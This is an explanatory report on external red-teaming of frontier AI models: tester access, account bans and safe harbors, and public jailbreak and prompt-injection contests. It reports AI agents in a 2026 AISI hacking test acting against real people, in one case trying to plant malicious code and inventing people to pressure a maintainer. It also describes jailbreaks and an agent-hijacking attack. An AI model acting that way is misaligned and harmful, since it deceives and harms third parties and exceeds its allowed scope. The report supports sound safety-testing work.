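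OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes similar work with AISI. From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and prototypes of the safeguards. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations to see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and selectively disabled other protections, which let AISI test parts of the system separately.

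The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would test them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Some faults were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the classifiers could have missed them.

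AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. That is plausible, but AISI couldn't test it because bans were turned off. A real attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts or finish before OpenAI acted on the warnings.

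CAISI attacked the version of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI released in July 2025, though early access had helped it understand how the system was built. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

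OpenAI does not mention relaxing any safeguards in this case, and CAISI's attack had to get past the existing ones. Early access to the system may have helped, but the team's knowledge of both conventional computer security and AI agents also helped.

### Later rounds in 2026

In the spring of 2026, AISI again tested OpenAI's safeguards, this time those meant to prevent the use of GPT-5.5 for hacking. Its specialists developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

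In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI also published early lessons from testing frontier developers' internal monitors.

Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models. It ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists the behaviours it studied: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels used to monitor AI, and coaching whistleblowers. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. Outsiders can use it to run similar audits without waiting for two companies to make a deal.

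In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with the developers' hacking filters off and internet access on, and ran it 122 times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in ten of those runs took action against real people and organisations, which AISI hadn't been looking for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

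Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty task instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

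AISI had wanted to measure how well the models could hack, but instead learned about their conduct. Because it had turned off the filters, it can't say whether the filters would have stopped the agents. The same day, OpenAI disclosed a similar case at its outside tester, Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. OpenAI said this test also ran with reduced safeguards.

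In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that outside evaluations must run with its blocking classifiers on. Unless Anthropic made an exception, this rule would prevent AISI from repeating the July test in the same form on a new Claude model.

### Whether ordinary access would have been enough

There is fairly direct evidence that relaxed access matters when testing a model's capabilities. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol, testers found the capability only when they used the helpful-only version. The same testers gave both versions the same task, so the difference in results must come from the versions themselves.

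The evidence is weaker for flaws in the safeguards themselves. OpenAI says the AI Security Institute (AISI) found failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find without the same access and expertise. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise says that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access. Both organizations were well placed to judge, but both had reason to speak well of a voluntary partnership. Neither compares AISI's findings with those of a similar team that had only an ordinary account.

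Without that comparison, no one can separate the effect of access from AISI's other advantages. Its specialists spent months on the work, met OpenAI's engineers about every week, and didn't have to worry about bans. Any of these might explain some of the vulnerability reports. Anthropic says that public bug bounties bring in many varied reports while specialist teams find subtler flaws, but that difference could also come from skill as much as access.

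CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent suggests that skilled testers can find serious flaws with the safeguards on. But CAISI might have found more flaws, or found these sooner, if OpenAI had turned some protections off. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had supplied the harmful requests and AISI may have drawn on its earlier work with the company.

OpenAI's argument also implies that if only a tester with inside access can find a flaw, few attackers will find it, so fixing it prevents less harm in the short term. The flaw may still be worth fixing, because attackers can have more time than testers and internal documents can leak. A developer could estimate how much such a flaw matters by asking a second team to look for it from an ordinary account.

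A proper control would need two teams of similar skill, working on the same model for the same number of hours. One would have an ordinary account, and the other would have helpful-only models, filter scores and internal documents. The developer would then check which serious flaws only one team had found, and whether each attack worked on the full product. One pair of teams would probably not be enough. If one team found twelve flaws and the other eight, the gap could be due to chance, because the totals of two equally good teams finding flaws independently at random would typically differ by about four.

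OpenAI and Anthropic could have run an easier check in their joint exercise by setting their filters to log what they would have blocked, without blocking it. They could then have published the share of harmful answers the filters would have stopped, so that readers would know how many of those answers an ordinary user could have received on the first attempt.

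## Protecting testers' accounts from suspension

In 2025 OpenAI turned off account bans for testers from the AI Security Institute, so they could trigger any number of warnings. Most testers have no such arrangement, and their attempts go through the same enforcement process as other users'.

### How a test leads to a ban

Suppose a graduate student sends a model 300 jailbreak attempts from her laboratory's account over a weekend. Automated tools check them first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with known illegal ones. These tools can flag a request without blocking the answer, so the student may not know that a request has counted against her.

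Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the entire API account. If the laboratory shares one account, the student's jailbreaks count against her colleagues too. OpenAI considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

A person may review the case next. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when its systems flag possible violence, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because automated tools can miss a user's intent. For violations in general, OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. The student therefore can't count on anyone reading her explanation of her research. A reviewer who did read it would have trouble verifying it, since people with bad intentions also claim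 to be researchers.

The penalties are a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters among its reasons for a warning, and says continued violations may lead to closure. It sends warnings first for "some" violations, so a tester may not get one. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a warning first either, according to the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, which compares three of the company's documents.

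A tester whose account is banned can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If the appeals and reversals mostly concern bans from the same six months, users contested about 3.5% of bans and won about 11% of the appeals. Anthropic doesn't count researchers separately, so their chances of winning an appeal could be much better or worse.

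The student's appeal may fare worse, because appeals exist mainly to correct mistakes. OpenAI asks people who appeal to explain why they believe their account was closed by mistake. But she did try to get around the safeguards, so the ban was correct under the rules as written. She needs a reviewer who will consider whether she acted in good faith.

Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security specialists says they lost their account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal in wording they had seen other users quote, so they inferred that no human had reviewed it. This is one user's unverified report, and a human reviewer could also have sent a form letter.

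### What a suspended researcher loses

The student may lose part of her evidence, along with the rest of her test and her other work with the model. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation, and the data a red-teamer needs are the conversations that caused the ban.

Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account. It also forbids others from giving them access, so a colleague who lends the student a login breaks the rules too. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may close that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

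A ban can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* summarises a Tom's Hardware report that the Argentine startup Belo lost access to Claude across more than 60 accounts after what Belo described as a vague notice of a policy violation. Nothing in the summary suggests that Belo was red teaming, but a university department that shares an organisational account runs the same risk.

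The risk of suspension changes what people choose to study. Longpre and colleagues found in conversations with other researchers that many wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a given kind of test. Some pick milder subjects, such as text instead of images. If that is common, outside researchers study the most dangerous behaviour least.

### The suspensions known in 2024

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared how seven companies treated outside researchers. The table shows the account-related part of their comparison, along with the suspensions they knew of.

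| Company | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons for a block | Had an appeals process | Known to have suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | In part | None found | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | None found | Yes |
| Inflection | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | None found | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes, most often |
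| Cohere | No | No | None found | No |

Researchers could download Meta's Llama 2 model, so they had no account that could be suspended. Cohere allowed adversarial tests of its API as long as testers reported the harmful output immediately and used it only to document the results. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but many researchers still hesitated to red team its models.

Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. The exception is Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen found that the company's image generator would reproduce copyrighted images, and he and Gary Marcus published the results as evidence of a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to make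 new accounts harder to open. It also added penalties for this kind of research to its terms of service, writing that it was "going to come find You and collect that money from You" if a user's knowing infringement cost it money.

The case shows why researchers don't want the developer to be the only judge of good faith. Southen's findings could have helped people sue Midjourney, so the company had a reason to stop him that was unrelated to misuse. But Southen co-wrote the 2024 paper, so its account of his suspensions is first-hand and one-sided.

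Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect. They drew on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. The sample left out people whom the rules had scared off or who never had access, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But researchers who had lost accounts had more reason to join a campaign for protection, which would make the problem look bigger. The paper establishes that at least four companies had suspended researchers, but not how often, or how many of the tests that led to suspensions followed reasonable rules.

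### The technical safe harbor

Under the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, a developer would voluntarily promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed time, and avoid harming users or their privacy. The developer would not be allowed to restrict research to avoid results that would hurt its interests. It would also have to offer an appeal and reinstate researchers it penalised wrongly.

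Longpre and colleagues describe two ways for outsiders to help decide who counts as a researcher. In the first, the developer relies on universities, government bodies or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance. It gives each of these partners API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests. Each partner authorises its own researchers and answers for any misuse traced to its keys. They suggested a pilot through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that already passed resources from AI companies to academics. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role, as the intermediary when outside researchers studied data on Meta's users.

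They themselves worry that developers could use advance approval to choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones. Shared keys create another problem. If a developer counts violations across a whole account, one reckless researcher could get a university's key suspended and cut off everyone who uses it. The university would then have a reason to approve only cautious projects.

Under the second approach, the developer can still suspend an account but commits to a fair review afterwards. It publishes its criteria, answers within a set time and gives reasons, ideally using an independent reviewer. This suits developers that don't want to share control over access, but any delay in the review keeps the researcher suspended for longer.

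Longpre and colleagues also sketch a process that combines advance registration with later review. Before starting, the researcher registers the project with names, affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics the test will cover. If the developer's systems later flag the account, its staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. If the project is registered, they check that the account belongs to a recognised research institution, that the violations match the registered plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A developer that still has concerns can suspend the account anyway, but must then tell the researcher's institution why. The researcher can appeal, and Longpre and colleagues suggest a limit of about 30 days.

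Registration is the best part of this design, because it is hard to invent a dated plan after being caught. But thirty days is long enough to use up all of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues assume for a pre-release evaluation. Southen, the one researcher whose case the paper describes in detail, might also have failed the affiliation check. He was an artist with no obvious institution to vouch for him, unless a nonprofit had taken him on.

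### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow in 2026

Neither company has adopted the general promise that Longpre and colleagues asked for. Both rely on permission instead. OpenAI's usage policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and, separately, "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI may grant a partner an exception after considering who the partner is, what it plans to do and what precautions it offers. The exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

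OpenAI doesn't define unsolicited safety testing. In a passage about using its models to train others, the same policies permit research described as "model evaluation and benchmarking". A researcher who runs a published set of harmful prompts through the API could plausibly describe the work as either unsolicited safety testing or model evaluation. Early in 2024, OpenAI had instead expanded protection for researchers by extending its legal safe harbor to academic safety research after reading a draft of the Longpre paper.

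Anthropic bans jailbreaking except by testers with prior authorisation. It now has an appeal form, though Longpre and colleagues could not find one in 2024. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* protects people who report software flaws, such as those in its website, but excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Someone who finds a flaw in Claude's safeguards has to report it through another channel.

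Developers that want to make the broader promise can use the wording in the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. Under it, the owner of an AI system exempts good-faith research from any conflicting restriction in its terms of service. That would remove the contractual ground for a ban, but someone would still have to make the automated systems account for the exemption, because they act on flags.

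### Ways of exempting a tester

The most direct method is to put the tester's account or API key on a list that enforcement staff, and preferably their software, check before acting. This fails if the tester sends requests from an account or key that isn't on the list, which is easy to do by accident. At Anthropic, a person's Claude account and their account on Claude Console, where developers manage API access, belong to separate organisations, and approval for its security programme doesn't carry over between them. A tester who moves from the chat window to the API to automate a test may therefore lose the protection.

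Another method is to issue accounts just for the test. An organiser can hand them out for a single event and close them afterwards, so participants don't risk accounts they need for other work. Anthropic does something similar in its standing bounty for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get free access to a model alias, a separate name for a model with the same filters as Anthropic's latest, most advanced one. They open a Console account with an email address issued by HackerOne and may use the alias only for authorised red teaming. Anthropic can tell their attacks from other traffic by the address and the alias.

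This arrangement covers little of what researchers might want to test. Participants look for universal jailbreaks that get the model to answer a set of dangerous biological questions, and they sign a confidentiality agreement. The arrangement doesn't help a sociologist who wants to publish a paper on racial bias. A separate test account also protects the tester's main account only if the developer's staff know not to link them. If they treat the test account as a banned user's second identity, they could ban the main account too.

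In other cases an intermediary, such as a contest website or a university, holds the API key and forwards testers' requests to the model. The testers never open accounts with the developer, so they have none to suspend, but they all lose access if the developer revokes the shared key. The intermediary needs its own record of who sent what so that it can remove one person before the developer cuts off everyone.

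Resellers such as OpenRouter also have an approval process for testers. The tester emails OpenRouter a description of the research, the models and hosting companies involved, the planned techniques and a timeline. OpenRouter generally takes five business days to decide, and it can refuse. It also offers to coordinate with the companies behind the models, which is useful to someone who wants to compare several models without negotiating a separate agreement for each.

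The drawback is that several companies can now end the test. The developer, the firm that hosts the model and the reseller each have their own terms, and permission from one doesn't bind the others. A tester with OpenAI's approval could still break OpenRouter's rules by testing there without permission. OpenAI limits its exceptions to the partner it approved, so a tester with OpenRouter's approval should also find out whether OpenAI has agreed. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required platforms to get its approval to resell direct access to its models.

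Testers with the same credentials may be treated differently depending on which company they buy access from. By default, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules.

### Standing programmes for security professionals

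OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax their hacking safeguards for people whose work they have verified. OpenAI launched its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in the spring of 2026.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
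| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on security work from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
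| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra too, and access to a specialised hacking model |

These programmes are for people who use a model to test other systems, and don't authorise anyone to test the model itself. Anthropic applies its usage policy in full at every tier, including the rule against jailbreaking. Members probably trigger fewer flags because the filters block less of their ordinary work, but a member who tries to get around Claude's remaining refusals is in much the same position as any other user.

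The programmes also cover only one field. Anthropic leaves its biology filters on for members, so a security firm allowed to write exploits would still be subject to them if it tested a pathogen question. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include writing exploits.

Even within those limits, testers can lose this protection. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation in one of the two upper tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed settings until it is back within the limit. At OpenAI, testers who use the API must name the programme in each request. OpenAI warns that the standard safeguards apply to any request to GPT-6.1 Terra that omits this setting or uses an older version of the API. A tester who overlooks this will test the model with the wrong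 safeguards and may be flagged.

OpenAI has also removed people's trusted access by mistake. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost their access, and that OpenAI told one of them the fault was on its end. OpenAI's help page apologises for what appears to be the same episode, in which a technical problem with verification led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. Those affected have to apply again under the current requirements and may not get back in. They kept their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so they lost less than they would have in a ban. Still, a promise of protection should cover the developer's own errors, and OpenAI left the affected users to fix this one by reapplying.

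### People who pose as researchers

Developers have an obvious objection to all of this. If researchers are safe from suspension, criminals will say that they are researchers.

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people do. Anyone can claim it, but only people who followed the rules can keep it, and the developer or a court decides afterwards whether they did. An impostor who never reports a flaw, or whose requests don't match any registered plan, loses protection. The argument comes from earlier work on social media research by Abdo and colleagues, who concluded that such a safe harbor would not enable malicious use any more than its absence would.

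This argument is convincing for promises not to sue, because a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. If a criminal falsely claims the promise's protection, the developer can show that the conditions weren't met and sue as before. A ban, however, stops the next request. A developer that waits for a review before suspending anyone keeps answering an impostor in the meantime, and it can't take back instructions the impostor has already copied. In the hypothetical example with a 0.2% success rate per attempt, giving an impostor 300 attempts instead of 20 raises the chance of at least one success from about 4% to about 45%.

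How long a developer can safely wait before suspending an account depends on the subject. Someone who falsely claims to be studying political bias and gets a few hundred extra biased answers has done little damage, so the developer can wait. With pathogens, even one good answer may do unacceptable harm. For such topics, it makes sense to pause the account at the first serious flag and have someone contact the registered institution within a day or two. The scheme sketched by Longpre and colleagues allows this, because it lets the developer suspend even a properly registered researcher. For testers working on these topics, the most valuable part of the promised protection is a fast and fair way to get their accounts back.

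Protecting an account from bans also leaves the model's refusals and the filters in place, unless the developer relaxes those too. An impostor with a protected account has more time to attack the safeguards but still has to get past them.

Identity checks make impersonation harder. OpenAI requires applicants for trusted access to show government identification through the verification company Persona and to use a hardware-backed passkey for later logins, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The identification check is likely to stop someone using a false name, and the passkey is likely to stop someone with a stolen password. Neither can show what a correctly identified person intends to do with the answers.

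Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider research outweigh the added risk of misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and that the trade-off deserves more empirical analysis. A developer could help by publishing how many registered researchers it has protected and how many of them turned out to be misusing the model.

### When bans should stay on

Protecting testers' accounts from suspension sometimes spoils the test. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards as a whole would stop an attacker has to include bans, because a real attacker would have to spend time and money replacing closed accounts.

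*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a hypothetical developer would handle suspicious accounts. A user who keeps making suspicious requests first gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks customers' identities so that a banned user can't simply sign up again. The main test, described earlier, only simulates these bans and adds time to the tester's score for each one.

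To work out how much time to add, a separate team looks for ways around the identity checks and tries to get a working account after a ban. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of checks, and may be able to take the amount of time from existing studies instead.

The time it takes to replace banned accounts can greatly change the estimate of how long an attack would take. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours of work and would have been banned 12 times along the way. If a replacement account takes 15 minutes, the total is 30 + 12 × 0.25 = 33 hours. If good identity checks raise that to four hours, the total is 30 + 12 × 4 = 78 hours for the same jailbreak and filters. The safety case then compares the total with estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. An attacker willing to spend 50 hours would succeed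 in the first case but give up in the second.

This calculation simplifies by treating every ban as a delay. A real attacker might be scared off by the first ban or might have bought a dozen accounts in advance. Also, if reviewers take two days to act on a flag, a tester who hears about the simulated ban immediately will stop and change tactics sooner than an attacker would have to. The developer should record when the ban would have taken effect and let the tester continue until then.

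When OpenAI worked with the AI Security Institute in 2025, it inferred from the warnings that a real attacker would eventually be banned. With this method, it could have reported when each ban would have come and whether the jailbreak was already working by then.

A developer that wants to test the people and software that carry out bans has to let some real bans happen instead of only simulating them, ideally without telling the reviewers which accounts belong to testers. The testers should use accounts created for the purpose, and the developer should agree in advance that a ban on one of them won't spread to the testers' other accounts or to their colleagues. If the developer only wants to measure what the model can do, or how well the filters work by themselves, it can switch bans off, because they would only interrupt the work.

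## Public contests and private arenas

In a public contest, hundreds or thousands of strangers attack the models, often within a few days, so the developer can't review each person before exempting them from bans, as it can with a graduate student who applies individually. Instead it deals with an organiser, which arranges access to the models, writes the rules, runs the judging and usually provides the platform where participants sign in. The developer relies on the organiser to know who sent each prompt and to remove anyone who breaks the rules.

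### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and the data company Scale AI built the platform.

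AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* reports that a few developers were interested in the event in 2022 but lost interest after ChatGPT came out that November. People were posting ChatGPT's failures online without telling OpenAI first, and the companies' lawyers and press officers grouped the organisers with them. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with college students in March and support from the White House science office brought the developers back. DEF CON also had to agree, because deliberately getting a model to produce hate speech broke the conference's code of conduct.

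The organisers needed API keys that "wouldn't get banned for repeatedly asking for inappropriate topics" and that allowed enough requests for a crowd. Scale AI took on the job because it already stored similar keys for most of the developers, who used it to collect human feedback for training. During negotiations, the organisers also agreed to hide which model was which and to delay disclosure until six months after the conference. Participants worked on locked-down laptops, which the organisers hoped would reduce the temptation to publish early.

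AI Village says attendees could test the models without violating terms of service. It doesn't give the wording of the developers' promise on bans, or say what would have happened if a developer had cut off a key during the event. Neither its account nor the press release describes an agreement about filters.

The developers evidently used different safety settings. According to the organisers' later report, parts of which are reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra safety layers. The published conversations don't identify the developer, so a reader can't tell whether a successful attack got past a full set of safeguards or almost none.

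Participants had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, such as getting a model to do arithmetic wrongly or invent a landmark. They submitted their successes to a panel of judges, who awarded points. At a rehearsal at Howard University, one of the organisers lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, and concluded that final grades needed more than one person.

The attacks that worked best were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants asked for a story or a role play, or spoke with authority about something false until the model agreed. This is useful because honest users do the same things by accident. But the average participant had only about eight conversations, so the contest provides little evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

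After a login fault on the first day, Scale AI changed how the organiser's platform sent data, and users' email addresses and passwords ended up in two sets of security logs. AI Village reports that both have since been scrubbed.

### The 2024 contest and an open model

The following year's contest had a single target, OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. To earn the larger bounties, participants had to show that OLMo systematically failed to behave as described in its model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs.

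Most participants began by submitting single jailbreaks. The judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and a $500 bounty for systematic failures, then found that people could mass-produce single jailbreaks. They stopped paying for these at the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed at first but went on to document broader failures and earned $2,350.

The prize for the best single report went to a participant who described the experience for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. This participant had also started with a jailbreak, but for the winning report posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist. OLMo made up their contents. The judges asked for 20 such prompts instead of the original eight. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

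The contest also used a filter, WildGuard, which the organisers had set up more permissively than they realised. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the answer itself, so OLMo could still comply. Participants couldn't see this setup, but many of their reports reflected it. The judges discovered it only while processing them, so even organisers who work with the developer can be wrong about which safeguards are on.

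Testers didn't need the Allen Institute's permission to attack OLMo, since they could have downloaded it and done so at home, with or without the filter. Having the model's parameters also lets testers use automated attacks that calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to work, although McGregor and colleagues note that the contest's tools did little to support this. The organisers planned the whole event in three months, less time than they had spent in 2023 just getting the developers to commit, though by 2024 they also had experience.

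They still wanted the developer's cooperation. The Allen Institute's researchers sat on the judging panel, explained to participants why their reports fell short, and updated the model card during the event. A tester working alone on a downloaded copy would have got none of this. The platform also logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not leave out the times OLMo had behaved well.

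### Events run with governments

In autumn 2024, the US standards agency NIST and Humane Intelligence held an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

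The organisers drew participants from the open round's 30 highest scorers for a smaller, closed event at a security conference that October. Humane Intelligence ran the event with a US government partner it did not name, and four developers had applied to have their products tested. Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets in both rounds as "aligned production models", so participants who reached the second round did not get access to a model without safeguards.

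Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has held two events. In the first, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The second, in January 2026, was by invitation only. Institutes in 14 countries each nominated five testers, who had three hours to extract hidden codes from simulated apps, first in English and then in a regional language.

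The codes made it easy to run the event safely. A tester who extracted one proved that the app could leak a secret, but the secret was worthless. Each tester had different codes, so copying someone else's answer didn't work. The rules also prohibited brute-force attacks and collaboration. IMDA built the apps on two models that anyone can download, SEA-LION and Google's Gemma, so it didn't need to negotiate over account bans.

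The *Challenge Report* (2026) shows why IMDA wanted testers from so many countries. Attacks that exploited how a model splits up text succeeded 53% of the time in the regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks that exploited an app's failure to recognise hidden intent across languages succeeded 59% of the time in the regional languages and 48% in English. In one such attack, a tester told an app in Khmer that they were learning the language and asked it to teach them the word that solved the level, and the app revealed the password. But attacks that relied on politeness or social authority succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%).

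### Gray Swan's arenas

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests as an ongoing business. On its Arena website, people compete to make AI models break their rules. The table compares three of these contests, using figures from Gray Swan and, for the last one, from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Result |
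|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, autumn 2024 | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | 10,000 submissions |
| AI agents, spring 2025 | Thousands | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 successful attacks |
| Hidden instructions to agents, published in March 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 successful attacks |

Gray Swan requires participants to be adults, register only once and write their attacks by hand. It excludes people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Participants may not share a jailbreak until Gray Swan has awarded the prizes, and they give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use what they submit for any purpose. For a small contest at the 2025 DEF CON, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page also forbids asking the model which company made it, and extends the ban on sharing jailbreaks to at least 30 days after the event.

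Such rules tend to favour the organiser. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* lets its organiser, the mobile industry association GSMA, change the judging criteria at any time without notice. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) allow it to suspend users if a supplier, such as a model's developer, cuts the company off.

An automated grader usually decides within moments whether an attack counts, and participants can appeal to a human. According to Gray Swan (2025), the UK's AISI helped calibrate the grader and handled all the appeals in the spring 2025 contest. That kept the decisions away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had helped pay for the prizes and whose models were among the targets. But seven of the 22 models remained anonymous in the published results at their developers' request. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks.

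Developers or organisers may also change a model's settings for a contest. In the prompt injection contest, ten of the 13 models ran with their reasoning mode off, to keep the comparison fair with models that have none. The results may not apply when those ten models run with reasoning on.

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack agents by prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that lets a model take actions in real products.

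Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that every model in the public Arena has its guardrails on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with unguarded models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan vets their participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. Kahn doesn't describe the vetting or say whether "unguarded" means a helpful-only model or an ordinary one with its filters off.

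Gray Swan uses simulated environments for all these tests and monitors the agents for signs of escape. In the Arena, a human must direct each agent, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving. AISI's test in July 2026, in which agents without hacking filters acted against real people, suggests this rule is sensible.

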